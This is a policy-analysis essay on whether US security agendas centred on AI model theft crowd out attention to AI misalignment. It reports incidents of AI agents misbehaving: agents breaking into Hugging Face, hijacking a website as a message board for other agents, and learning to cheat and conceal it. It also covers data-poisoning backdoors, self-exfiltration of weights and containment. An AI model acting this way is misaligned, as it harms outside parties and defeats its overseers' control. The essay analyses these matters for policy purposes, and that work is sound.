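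| Text | Theft | Misalignment or loss of control | Office for misalignment | Deadline or money for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate framework, April 2024 | Named | Not named | None | None |
| *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | Named, at length | Named | A proposed government project | None |
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Named | In part: malicious acts by a model on its own | AI Safety Institute | 180 days |
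| Zelikow and colleagues, December 2024 | Indirectly, through RAND's security levels | Named as one of two main threats | One or more lead institutions, still to be chosen | Action in 2025, no sum |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Named | Named as one of three main threats | None | None |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Named | In part: research on controlling AI | Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency | None |
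| House defence bill, July 2026 | Not named | Not named, but possible under "AI-related issues" | The Pentagon, for its own systems | None |
| Senate bill S. 5601, September 2026 | Named | Not named | None | None |

The clearest difference is that all three outside texts treat loss of control as a threat in its own right, while none of the official texts does so outright. Two of the official texts do cover part of it.

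#### The outside texts

The outside texts fit poorly with the idea that people who think in terms of national security overlook misalignment. Zelikow and colleagues divide the threats that the American government must evaluate into two kinds. One is hostile states and people using the most advanced models, and the other is loss of control of a misaligned, highly capable model. They want governments to put one or more institutions in charge of the most sensitive evaluations. But they discuss the danger from enemies at much greater length, and introduce their agenda as preparation for "what the worst people in the world might do".

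Hendrycks and colleagues depart further from the expected pattern, because they play down theft by the strongest states. They consider it implausible that American companies could keep out a rival superpower. They write that at most of these companies, at least a tenth of the researchers are Chinese citizens, that many other researchers probably couldn't get a security clearance, and that removing all these people would send talent abroad. They would settle for security that stops well-resourced terrorists and insiders who want to publish the weights for ideological reasons. They think publication could be much worse than theft by another superpower, because it would give everyone access to the model.

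They also describe loss of control in a way that intelligence agencies can easily use. If one state might lose control of a very powerful AI, every other state is in danger, so rivals have a reason to watch its projects and threaten to sabotage them. This treats misalignment as a foreign threat, so it is less useful when the project belongs to an American company and the government worried about it is American.

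Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, helped write both texts, so they are not independent evidence. Aschenbrenner had no part in either, and he is more worried about Chinese espionage than any of their authors. He compares AI companies' secrets to submarine blueprints and says the companies protect them like ordinary office software. Yet he too devotes a chapter to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

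#### The official texts

Biden's memorandum set deadlines for both threats. It gave officials 90 days to recommend how intelligence priorities could better cover foreign spying on American AI. It gave the AI Safety Institute 180 days to begin voluntary tests of at least two frontier models, including tests of whether they could carry out malicious acts on their own. The memorandum assigned the two jobs to different people, so it did not obviously divert effort from one to the other.

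Under Trump's AI Action Plan, defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies, along with the Commerce Department's testing centre, would help developers protect their work from hackers and insiders. The plan also calls for a research programme on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), control and robustness, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, would lead the programme. The stated reason is that unpredictable AI is hard to use where national security is at stake.

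This research is one of more than 90 items in the plan and has no budget attached, so *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, overstates its importance by putting it "at the heart" of the plan. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) also notes that the plan applies mainly to the government, not to private companies. DARPA could therefore fund a better way to control models without any developer having to adopt it.

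The Senate framework is the clearest example of a security agenda that omits misalignment. It would have required developers of the largest models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers, and to get a licence before releasing a model. The licensing body would have considered only those four dangers. A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risk of AI beyond human control, asked the senators to widen the framework. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) warned that increasingly autonomous systems could cause a catastrophe even when well-meaning people used them.

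Fear of AI-assisted weapons probably displaced misalignment from the senators' framework, if anything did. Theft appears in only part of one sentence, which would require developers to meet cybersecurity standards so that models are not leaked early or stolen. A test of whether espionage crowds out misalignment would have to separate its effect from that of the larger concern about weapons.

Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601 on 29 September 2026, the day of the White House Accord. It covers companies that have Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million and either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. These contractors would have to describe their defences against theft and tampering and report incidents such as espionage, unauthorised access, exfiltration and sabotage. *Bipartisan Senate bill would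 push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the bill as combining new reporting requirements with voluntary guidance.

A lawyer could argue that a model copying out its own weights is "exfiltration". The bill would also require notice within 72 hours of any development that presents an acute national security risk, whatever its source. But the bill's title refers to insider threats, and Banks said it was meant to stop adversaries from stealing American technology. A contractor would have to decide for itself whether to report a deceptive model.

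Nothing in the eight texts suggests that writers drop misalignment to make room for theft. Four of the six that name theft outright mention misalignment at least in part, as does one of the other two. These numbers are far too small to settle the matter. Naming a threat in a document also takes no real effort, so crowding out, if it happens, would appear when someone has to do the work of addressing these threats.

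### Where the two compete

Attention to theft can reduce work on misalignment only if both need the same scarce resource. Much of the effort against espionage uses different people and money. FBI agents who track foreign intelligence officers would not otherwise be testing neural networks, and their salaries do not come from an alignment budget.

Security agendas are more likely to compete with misalignment work for people who understand frontier models. Zelikow and colleagues wrote in 2024 that governments lacked the technical teams for the most demanding threat evaluations and that most of the relevant expertise was in a handful of companies. The Commerce Department's centre has to examine foreign models for backdoors as well as test American ones. If ten people can do both kinds of work, the time they spend on a Chinese model leaves less for finding deception in American ones. Senior officials'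 time is scarcer still, since there is only one director of national intelligence, who can consider only a limited number of subjects each week.

Budgets are weak evidence that security agendas crowd out misalignment. Congress funds the FBI and the Commerce Department's centre through the same annual spending bill, so the two formally compete. The extra $73.2 million that the Justice Department requested for FBI counterintelligence is more than seven times the centre's $10 million annual budget. But that comparison shows only that work against theft gets more money. Showing displacement would require evidence that Congress or the White House cut one to pay for the other, and nobody has produced any. The centre's budget may be small because it had few supporters.

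Time in Congress can run short too. The House passed its defence bill by 219 votes to 206 in July, but the Senate stalled after a vote to open debate failed. When members returned after the November elections, they had "very little time" for a long list of national security business, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The House's programme for reporting AI incidents could be dropped in negotiations over the bill, which also involve disputes about Iran and the total defence budget.

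#### Secrecy

Secrecy could harm work on misalignment even if officials gave the problem as much attention as before. Zelikow and colleagues want a small circle of allies to do the most sensitive evaluations. Aschenbrenner would move all research staff into shielded rooms, divide information strictly among them, and subject them to extreme vetting and constant monitoring. Those measures would make espionage harder, but they would also exclude many of the outside researchers who study misalignment, including foreigners who could not get a clearance.

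METR and Redwood Research, both outside OpenAI and the government, published investigations of the agents' behaviour in the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI's models and records had been classified, the investigators would have needed clearances and permission to publish. Researchers elsewhere might never have learned that the agents set up their own message board.

Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that officials and companies worked on secret safety measures while lawmakers attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". Those measures might address misalignment well, but outside researchers cannot check them or build on them.

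However, a company may be more willing to admit an embarrassing failure to a few cleared officials than to the public. As a partial remedy, Zelikow and colleagues also propose having separate institutions share what the small circle learns with a wider community. This would preserve general lessons but be less useful to a researcher who needs to run experiments on the model.

### Where security also helps

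A model that tries to copy its weights to an outside computer faces many of the same obstacles as a thief. Limiting outgoing traffic from the servers would slow down either one, as would requiring two people to approve certain commands, provided the model can't impersonate them. Aschenbrenner calls security "the first line of defense against uncontrolled or misaligned AI systems" and wants developers to build and test the most dangerous systems on computers with no outside connection.

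Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, make the overlap part of their method. They study attacks that secretly change a model, for example by planting text in its training data to create a backdoor. Experiments have shown that 250 malicious documents can be enough. Their list of possible attackers includes misaligned AI agents alongside states, human insiders and terrorists. They propose four defences, and these differ in how much they help with misalignment that has no attacker behind it:

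- Protecting the computers, with access controls and logs that nobody can alter, would restrict an agent as well as an intruder.
- Auditing the training data would find planted text but might miss the ordinary data and rewards that taught a model the wrong goal.
- Examining the finished model for hidden behaviour could reveal a fault whatever caused it.
- Monitoring the model in use and blocking harmful actions also works without knowing the cause.

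The two researchers complain that protection against tampering gets too little attention, while confidentiality, which includes preventing theft of the weights, gets some. They don't claim that work on confidentiality crowds it out. They attribute the gap to the fact that nobody has yet produced a framework for tampering like the one RAND produced for weights. Misalignment might get less attention than theft for the same reason.

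Security work overlaps only partly with alignment research, because it mostly controls where a misaligned model can go, while alignment research tries to change what the model does. Background checks on engineers don't change a model's behavior, and a well-guarded building doesn't stop a model from sabotaging research inside it or from misbehaving after the company has sold access to millions of customers.

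#### A lead over China

Aschenbrenner also argues that preventing theft would give American developers more time to make very powerful systems safe. He thinks a lead of one or two years over China would leave a reasonable margin for this, but with a lead of only one or two months, they would race and nobody would have time for precautions. If China stole the weights of a model that could automate AI research, the American lead might disappear at once.

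This argument depends on developers using their lead for safety work. A company with an eighteen-month lead could use a year of it to test its models, or it could try to extend the lead. American companies also compete with each other, and keeping secrets from China does not slow their domestic rivals. Aschenbrenner acknowledges a similar problem with security, where a measure that slows research by 10 percent may serve the country but hurt a company that adopts it alone. His solution is government involvement, and developers would probably need similar outside pressure before they used a lead for alignment.

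#### Bringing officials to the subject

National security concerns can also introduce officials to misalignment. DARPA's role in control research was proposed because the military wants reliable systems. Gillibrand has said the Pentagon is moving to deploy powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place". According to The Vanguard USA, the rapid notification clause in S. 5601 grew out of her earlier bill on safe and accountable military AI. This allowed a senator concerned mainly about theft and one also concerned about guardrails to support the same text.

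The agents' break-in at Hugging Face had a similar effect in the House. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded by seeking to add containment language to a major AI bill. Containment means keeping a model within set limits, and it is both a security measure and a safeguard against misalignment. But officials who come to misalignment through incidents like this one may stop at containment, because it is the part that resembles work they already know.

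### Measuring the net effect

Whether security agendas help or harm on balance depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose a developer adds $10 million to its security budget, taking $2 million of that from alignment research, and spends $4 million of the $10 million on measures that would also contain a misaligned model. If a dollar of containment does half as much good against misalignment as a dollar of alignment research, the gain offsets the loss. If it does more, the security spending helps on balance.

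No published study appears to have estimated this net effect, and the closest evidence concerns public opinion. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments, with 10,800 participants in all, on whether stories about AI threatening human survival distract people from its present harms. The stories made people worry more about catastrophe but not less about present harms, which counts against the idea that concern about AI is a fixed quantity. But people can take on another worry without giving one up, so the result may not carry over to an agency, which has to find and pay each analyst it adds.

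A direct test would need monthly counts of the staff working on each threat in several agencies, before and after an event that raised concern about theft but not misalignment. Researchers could then compare the affected agencies with similar unaffected ones. If misalignment staff grew from six to seven in the affected agencies and from six to nine elsewhere, the estimated crowding out would be two people per agency, assuming both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Records of which budget requests managers rejected, and why, would help confirm the crowding out.

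Something close to such an event happened in November 2026. In late October the *New York Times* had reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive at a major Nvidia customer was a Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the affair strengthened a bipartisan push to add limits on AI chip exports to the defence bill. Also in November, House members from both parties founded an AI safety caucus that gained more than two dozen members. It plans to advise Congress when AI systems "malfunction or are compromised", a phrase that covers both misalignment and attack. To expand the reporting of safety incidents, Representative Lori Trahan was also rewriting the bill that Subramanyam had hoped to amend.

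Interest in misalignment did not collapse when a spy scandal dominated the news. This is weak evidence against crowding out, because the scandal involved chips rather than stolen models, and an election that week had raised interest in both issues. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

Premise 4 is therefore unproven. It is most plausible for a few shared resources, such as specialists who can test models and the time of senior officials, and least plausible for the large part of counterintelligence that has never involved alignment. The final defence bill could add a little evidence. If negotiators adopt the chip limits and drop the House's incident reporting programme, that would be consistent with crowding out, but they might also drop the programme because the Pentagon objected or time ran out. Only the negotiators could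 say whether they traded it for the chip limits.

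## Whether the legibility gap alone explains the difference in attention

Premise 5 can hold despite the doubts about crowding out. But it attributes the whole difference in attention to misalignment's poor fit with official categories, and people who follow or help make American AI policy offer at least six other explanations: there is more evidence of theft; developers want help against it; the president dislikes measures that might slow AI; locks and guards are easier to supply than an aligned model; some people worried about misalignment chose to talk to officials about spies; or officials think the danger from misalignment is small.

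All six explanations would result in theft getting more attention than misalignment, so the size of the gap in attention can't distinguish them from legibility. They differ in what else we should expect to see.

| Explanation | If it is the main cause | If legibility is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Attention to misalignment jumps once it has harmed outsiders | Attention stays low until the problem has a category and an office |
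| Commercial interest | Officials act when developers want them to | Developers' wishes make little difference |
| Politics | Officials reject whatever slows AI, including measures against theft | Officials favour measures against theft whatever they cost in speed |
| Tractability | Officials adopt simple remedies for runaway agents as readily as remedies for theft | Officials neglect even the simple remedies |
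| Advocates' choice | Officials respond when advocates speak plainly about misalignment | Plain speaking fails |
| Sincere disagreement | Officials who think the risk is large act on it | Even those officials have nowhere to send the problem |

### Evidence of harm

Before 2026, an official comparing the two threats would have found decades of espionage convictions but only laboratory experiments on misalignment. An official with limited money could reasonably start with the danger that has already hurt someone. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who sits on several AI and cybersecurity subcommittees, seems to reason this way. He told the *New York Times* reporters Sanger and Volz that the Hugging Face attack was "a real warning sign."

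This explanation fits much of what happened next. Lawmakers and aides from both parties told the two reporters that until September, many members of Congress had noticed AI only because the public disliked data centres. Concern then rose quickly, although misalignment still had no category or office of its own. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants governments to slow AI down, credits the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon above all. Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, accused his employer and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

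Coxon's resignation brought a warning but no new victim. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack almost eight weeks before he posted his accusation on 8 September. If evidence of harm were enough to get its attention, Congress should have reacted in July, or at the latest in August, when investigators published the details. Publicity and the approaching election probably mattered too.

The evidence explanation also does not easily account for the attention to theft. Officials treat the theft of frontier weights by a state as a real danger without a confirmed case, because foreign services have stolen so much else. They can count a stolen chip design as evidence about model weights because both fall into the category of economic espionage. Threat reports had no such shared category for a robot arm that fools its camera and an agent that runs past a coin. A category lets officials add up cases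 that would look like curiosities on their own, so legibility produces part of the difference in evidence.

Officials also don't always demand the same amount of proof. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney argued that the government had to act on even a remote chance of terrorists acquiring a nuclear weapon, which became known as the one percent doctrine. Sanger and Volz compare this with an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, that the risk of mass extinction from AI over the next decade is above 10 percent. The comparison is imperfect because Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement that nobody can check, and Cheney was reacting to an attack that had killed almost 3,000 people. But it shows that an American government has accepted a very low standard of evidence when it had an enemy in mind.

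### What developers want

If a spy steals a developer's model, the developer is a victim who needs help. But if the model breaks into another company, the developer is the source of the harm, and the obvious response is to restrict the developer. We would therefore expect companies to seek the government's involvement in cases of theft and resist it in cases of misalignment.

Companies can influence officials. Michael Garcia, who was associate chief of policy at CISA until June 2026, told Sanger and Volz that technology executives call the president when they hear of a policy they dislike, and that the policy is then changed or dropped. His quoted remarks don't name a specific policy, so they show that this kind of pressure works but not that companies used it to avoid rules on misalignment.

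The companies' comments on the AI Action Plan in March 2025 fit the expected pattern fairly well. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* reports that Anthropic asked the government to help strengthen security at AI laboratories and to tighten export controls, while Google wanted to avoid "overbroad disclosure requirements" and responsibility for customers' misuse of its models. Anthropic accepted, though, that developers should have to test their models if evidence showed a critical national security risk. That month, Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) observed that leading AI companies had moved from warning of dangers to promising growth and victory over China.

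OpenAI shifted toward supporting AI regulation in September 2026. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. The company asked Congress for common testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity requirements and incident reporting. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that OpenAI also endorsed four Californian bills, some of which it had previously lobbied against. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that another OpenAI statement backed mandatory outside safety reviews. Three days after Lehane's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that government regulation would be the most effective way to control the pace of AI.

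Critics close to the White House replied that such rules would protect the leading companies by raising costs for smaller ones. That criticism is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's proposal, which would exempt open models. The rules would apply only to the handful of companies with the most powerful models, so a smaller company would face the costs only if it caught up with them.

There are better commercial explanations for why companies request rules. The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may prefer a company that appears to welcome supervision. A rule that binds everyone also keeps a cautious company from losing ground to a careless one. A company could have either motive and still be alarmed. But commercial interest predicts very little if it can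 explain both why companies resist rules and why they request them.

The months after September are more informative because two leading developers were asking for binding federal rules and did not get them. Their resistance therefore cannot explain the absence of rules then. Other parts of the industry disagreed with them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, blamed the cybersecurity business for stirring up fear.

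The approval of Nvidia's chip sales to China also shows that commercial interests can override security concerns even when the threat is fully legible. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months before the administration allowed the sales. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

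Companies also control much of the evidence about their own models. The Standard reports that OpenAI officials knew for weeks before the public did that the company's agents had hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. OpenAI could have gone to the police as a victim if a thief had done this, but because its own agents did it, disclosing the incident meant embarrassment and perhaps liability. Evidence about misalignment is therefore scarce partly for commercial reasons.

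### Staying ahead of China

When a reporter asked President Trump on 10 September whether he worried that AI might lead to human extinction, he said no and that his concern was failing to "win AI". Four days later, he rejected new guardrails in a social media post. He blamed a conspiracy for the public's fears and wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*. CNN (2026) reports that he had earlier called fears about AI a "hoax" and later praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

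The officials he chose for the Super Intelligence Force make a similar argument in milder words. In an interview on 30 September, its chairman, Jay Clayton, rejected a pause on more advanced models and said existing laws could deal with harms from AI. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). MeriTalk reports that Scott Kupor, one of his deputies, argued that slowing down at home would not stop America's adversaries because there was "no magical kill switch" for the technology.

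Kupor has a reasonable argument against a long pause by the United States alone. It is much weaker against incident reporting or independent audits, which need not take long. Clayton goes further and claims that being first makes the dangers easier to manage. That resembles Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for keeping a lead over China and has the same weakness, since Clayton's remarks include no requirement that a developer use the lead for safety work.

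Clayton's favourite comparison, aviation, supports binding rules. He said that America had "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time", in remarks carried by Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It did so with the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which required pilots to hold licences and aircraft to pass inspections. Much of the young aviation industry wanted the law because passengers' fear hurt business. Seventy years later, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, Congress ended the safety regulator's duty to promote aviation.

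If politics is the main cause, we would expect the administration to oppose measures according to how much they slow American AI, whichever threat they address. The record mostly fits this. The White House accepted an accord under which companies monitor the alignment of their own models, because this delayed them little. It also dropped the export rule on model weights that it had inherited, mainly because of the accompanying limits on chips, even though the rule would have helped protect weights from China.

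The export restriction on two Anthropic models in June 2026 is an exception, if fear of adversaries motivated it. This is only one case, but it suggests that a threat from a foreign enemy can sometimes outweigh the preference for speed.

The change from Biden to Trump gives a cleaner comparison, because the FBI, the NSA and the Commerce Department kept the same laws and mostly the same staff when Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, which had covered the evasion of human control. The president's view of regulation had changed, while misalignment was no harder for the agencies to understand than before. A sympathetic president was not enough either, since the Commerce Department never finished its reporting rule under Biden.

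Garcia describes how this preference affects lower-ranking officials. Former officials told Sanger and Volz that some in the administration wanted to do more about AI safety but did not want to cross Trump. Garcia called this reluctance "a fear of getting ahead of the president". Those in the administration who wanted to do more evidently understood the problem well enough to want action.

Rivalry with China still contributes to both the politics and the legibility. It gives security institutions a named actor, which makes theft easy to recognise, and it is also the administration's main argument against slowing down. As with distillation, fear of China may account for some of the difference in attention that official categories seem to explain.

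### Available remedies

A company can buy much of what it needs to prevent theft by limiting traffic out of its servers, vetting employees and dividing up secrets. It cannot buy an aligned model in the same way, because researchers do not know how to produce one reliably or prove that they have succeeded. An official who must show results within a year therefore has good reason to fund security. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to this view when they recommend spending the next dollar on control instead of alignment.

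But if a lack of remedies had held officials back, we would expect them to have adopted the remedies that exist. Narayanan and Kapoor think known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but no federal law yet requires a developer to isolate agents during tests, keep a reliable record of what the agents do, or report an escape.

A pending bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran shows how modest such a requirement could be. Developers would have to maintain the technical ability to turn off their most advanced models, and the secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown if a threat emerged. CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security, so the bill would partly fill the gap in authority that keeps the agency from acting inside an AI company. A shutdown order could not recall a copy that a model had already placed on someone else's computer,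 but developers could comply with the bill without a scientific breakthrough.

Theft is also harder to prevent than it looks, yet the government keeps trying. RAND's highest security level requires measures that no developer is known to have in place. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that American companies could keep out a rival superpower at all.

Governments do not normally avoid problems because they are hard. DARPA, for example, exists to fund research that may fail. The difficulty of alignment can explain why officials do not order companies to build aligned models, but it is a poor explanation for why they leave containment voluntary or give the Commerce Department's testing centre only $10 million a year.

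Where tractability does matter, it overlaps heavily with legibility, because two of the six tests of a legible threat are whether institutions have an instrument for dealing with it and a measure of success. A defender of premise 5 could therefore count every missing remedy as a case of poor legibility. That would save the premise but make it less informative, since "officials neglect misalignment because it is illegible" would then partly mean that they neglect it because nobody has solved it.

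### How advocates made their case

Officials hear about unfamiliar dangers from people who come to warn them. If these advocates expect officials to lose interest when they hear the word "misalignment", they may talk about Chinese spies instead. The officials' focus on espionage would then partly reflect the advocates' choices.

Few advocates have described such a choice in public. Wiblin comes closest, in a plan he published after the November 2026 elections. He believes that without a slowdown, developers will more likely than not build superintelligent machines that are misaligned and able to hide it. Yet his plan for the new Congress begins with measures both parties already like, and his first example addresses the theft of model weights by China. He thinks it "entirely possible" that this is already happening, although no one has publicly confirmed it. Congress could order companies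 to fix their security before they train more powerful models.

Lawmakers could vote for that proposal to stop spies, and until companies met the standard, it would also delay the training that worries Wiblin most. He treats export controls similarly, as a popular measure that would give the United States more bargaining power if it ever wanted an AI treaty with China.

He explains the order of his list by counting votes. A bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, but overriding a presidential veto takes 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House. He thinks security measures might win 70, 80 or even 90 senators, while the president would probably veto rules that slow AI down. He therefore leads with theft for political reasons, and doesn't suggest that lawmakers can't understand misalignment. He says these measures would not be enough. His plan also came too late to explain the agendas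 of earlier years.

Other texts are consistent with the same tactic, but none contains an admission of it. An advocacy group helped write the memorandum that presents misaligned models as insider threats. The safety proposals that Transformer highlighted from Anthropic's 2025 comments concern national security tests, export controls and laboratory security. None mentions misalignment, which the company was founded partly to address. *A Playbook for AI Policy*, an early guide from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, begins its list of measures with defending laboratories from hacking and espionage, and puts mandatory reporting of AI malfunctions several items later. That order doesn't establish a motive, since the institute may simply consider theft more urgent.

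Other advocates took the opposite approach. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, publicly asked laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months. The laboratories carried on, but Biden's order followed later that year. In 2025 ControlAI, a London campaign group, published an account of briefing more than 70 British parliamentarians that recommended telling them directly about the risk of extinction. These are campaigners' own accounts of their success, and neither shows that plain speaking caused a policy, but they suggest that officials can follow the argument when someone makes it.

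Advocates' choices probably magnify an existing difference. They lead with theft because they expect officials to welcome it, and the resulting agenda makes officials look even less interested in misalignment than they were. The tactic is also risky, because the more often a campaigner tells Congress that China is about to steal America's lead, the harder it becomes to ask America to slow down.

### Honest doubts about the risk

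Some people have heard the arguments about misalignment and think they are wrong. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, said Coxon's warnings were part of a media operation to frighten the public into accepting regulation.

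An essay in Breakthrough Journal gives the sceptical case in more detail. Its two writers have spent their careers disputing environmentalists' predictions of catastrophe and claim no expertise in AI. They accept that criminals and governments can do terrible damage with it. But they call the idea of misalignment "incoherent", because people apply the word both to a model that obeys a request to help make a bioweapon and to one that disobeys its instructions by hacking a website.

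Defining misalignment more narrowly as a departure from what the model's developer or deployer intended resolves most of this objection. If a developer trains its model to refuse help with weapons, the model in the first case is misaligned with the developer even though it obeys the user. The objection still partly holds when the developer and the customer want different things, because the definition does not specify whose intention counts.

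The essay explains the Hugging Face attack much as alignment researchers would. In its account, training had rewarded undetected cheating, so the agents learned to cheat and to conceal it, and OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks in a poorly secured environment. The essay takes this as proof that the agents had no will of their own, but what it describes is still misalignment in the narrow sense, which requires only that training produced behaviour the developer did not want.

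They are more convincing when they point out that every high-profile incident happened in testing, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. They compare these tests to test flights that push a new aircraft to its limits. The analogy is imperfect because the models damaged other people's property during testing. Even so, someone can accept all the facts of 2026 and still believe that commercial models with ordinary safeguards are reasonably safe.

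It is hard to tell which doubts are sincere. Nvidia profits from the expansion of AI, so Huang's dismissal of the warnings suits his business. Sceptics also accuse developers of self-interest, because warning that their models are dangerous advertises how powerful they are. The more than 1,000 employees of AI companies who signed a petition in July for a way to slow development are more convincing, because a slowdown could cost them money.

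Sincere disagreement does not seem to be the main cause, since Garcia's account suggests that some officials who considered the risk large did not dare to act on it. Disagreement matters most at the top, where the president's disbelief, sincere or not, limits what everyone below him can do. Disagreement has little to do with legibility, because Bessent and Sacks seem to understand the warnings.

### Three comparisons

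Theft is the first test of premise 5. If legibility alone determined how governments respond, developers should have strong official protection against theft, the more legible threat, but they still choose and pay for much of their own. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic recruiting from American intelligence agencies to defend themselves against foreign ones. Mint reports that OpenAI trains its staff with imagined approaches by spies, including a stranger with a child at a playground who asks friendly questions about work. Legibility has brought attention and investigators to theft, but it has not led to a binding security standard for frontier developers.

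Britain's official definition of an insider covers only people, like most American definitions, and its security services are no less used to looking for spies. Yet the British government and its partners put about £27 million into outside research on alignment. Misalignment's poor fit with security categories did not prevent this, partly because the government gave the work to a science department.

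Britain differs from the United States in other ways, though. Google DeepMind is based in London, but most frontier developers are American, so Britain would lose less if the industry slowed down, and it has no serious prospect of beating China on its own. Those differences favour the commercial and political explanations. The British figures also don't show that misalignment gets as much attention as theft there, because nobody publishes what the security services spend on protecting AI models.

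The third comparison, between two events in 2026, gives more support to the legibility explanation. By early December, more than four months after OpenAI linked the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, the federal government had issued no binding rule in response. Officials met the signatories of the White House Accord on 3 December and set some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors and announce how they would monitor alignment by the end of the year. They will "aim to" have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January.

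The Nvidia spy story broke on 29 October. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. A week later, the department added Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer at the centre of the story, and six other companies to its trade restriction list.

The department could move that fast because it already had an office, a legal power and a months-long investigation of Megaspeed for suspected smuggling. No office had been collecting similar evidence on misaligned AI agents, and no agency had a clear power to write a rule about them. We would expect this difference if espionage is more legible to institutions than misalignment.

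However, the file had not led to a public penalty before the scandal. Lau and colleagues summarise *New York Times* reporting that Commerce agents investigated until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The right category and office made quick action possible, but officials acted only once waiting had become more politically damaging.

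Congress shows a similar contrast. In 2023 the House created a select committee on China within days of starting a new session. A select committee on AI has been harder to create, partly because some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. Sanger and Volz point out that AI touches technology, jobs and the military, so it doesn't clearly belong to any existing committee. This overlap can delay a decision as much as having no responsible committee would.

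### Necessary, sufficient or contributing

The legibility gap alone does not make a government neglect misalignment. Britain has much the same gap but paid for alignment research. The Biden administration had it too, and still imposed a reporting requirement.

The legibility gap is probably not necessary to explain the difference in attention either. If Congress created an office for misalignment, with a doctrine, a budget and a sensible test, the president would still oppose rules he thought might slow American companies, and he could leave the office without a director. Some officials would still consider the danger small. Theft would very likely still get more attention, though perhaps by a smaller margin.

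Legibility is therefore one contributing cause, and premise 5 is false. For the United States in late 2026, politics better explains why nothing binding has followed from the incidents. Developers were asking for rules, remedies for part of the problem existed, and AI had mattered to many voters, but the administration still declined. Legibility better explains how officials act once they decide to. They open a breach report, write an export rule or look for someone to prosecute, and they act fastest where they already have a file.

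The blame can't sensibly be divided into percentages. If a rule on misalignment needs both an agency with the power to write it and a president willing to allow it, and neither exists, then either obstacle is enough to block the rule, and removing only one changes nothing. Biden's unfinished reporting rule and Trump's revocation of the order behind it suggest that the real case is somewhat similar. An advocate who wins a new category for misalignment may see no result for years and wrongly conclude that categories never mattered.
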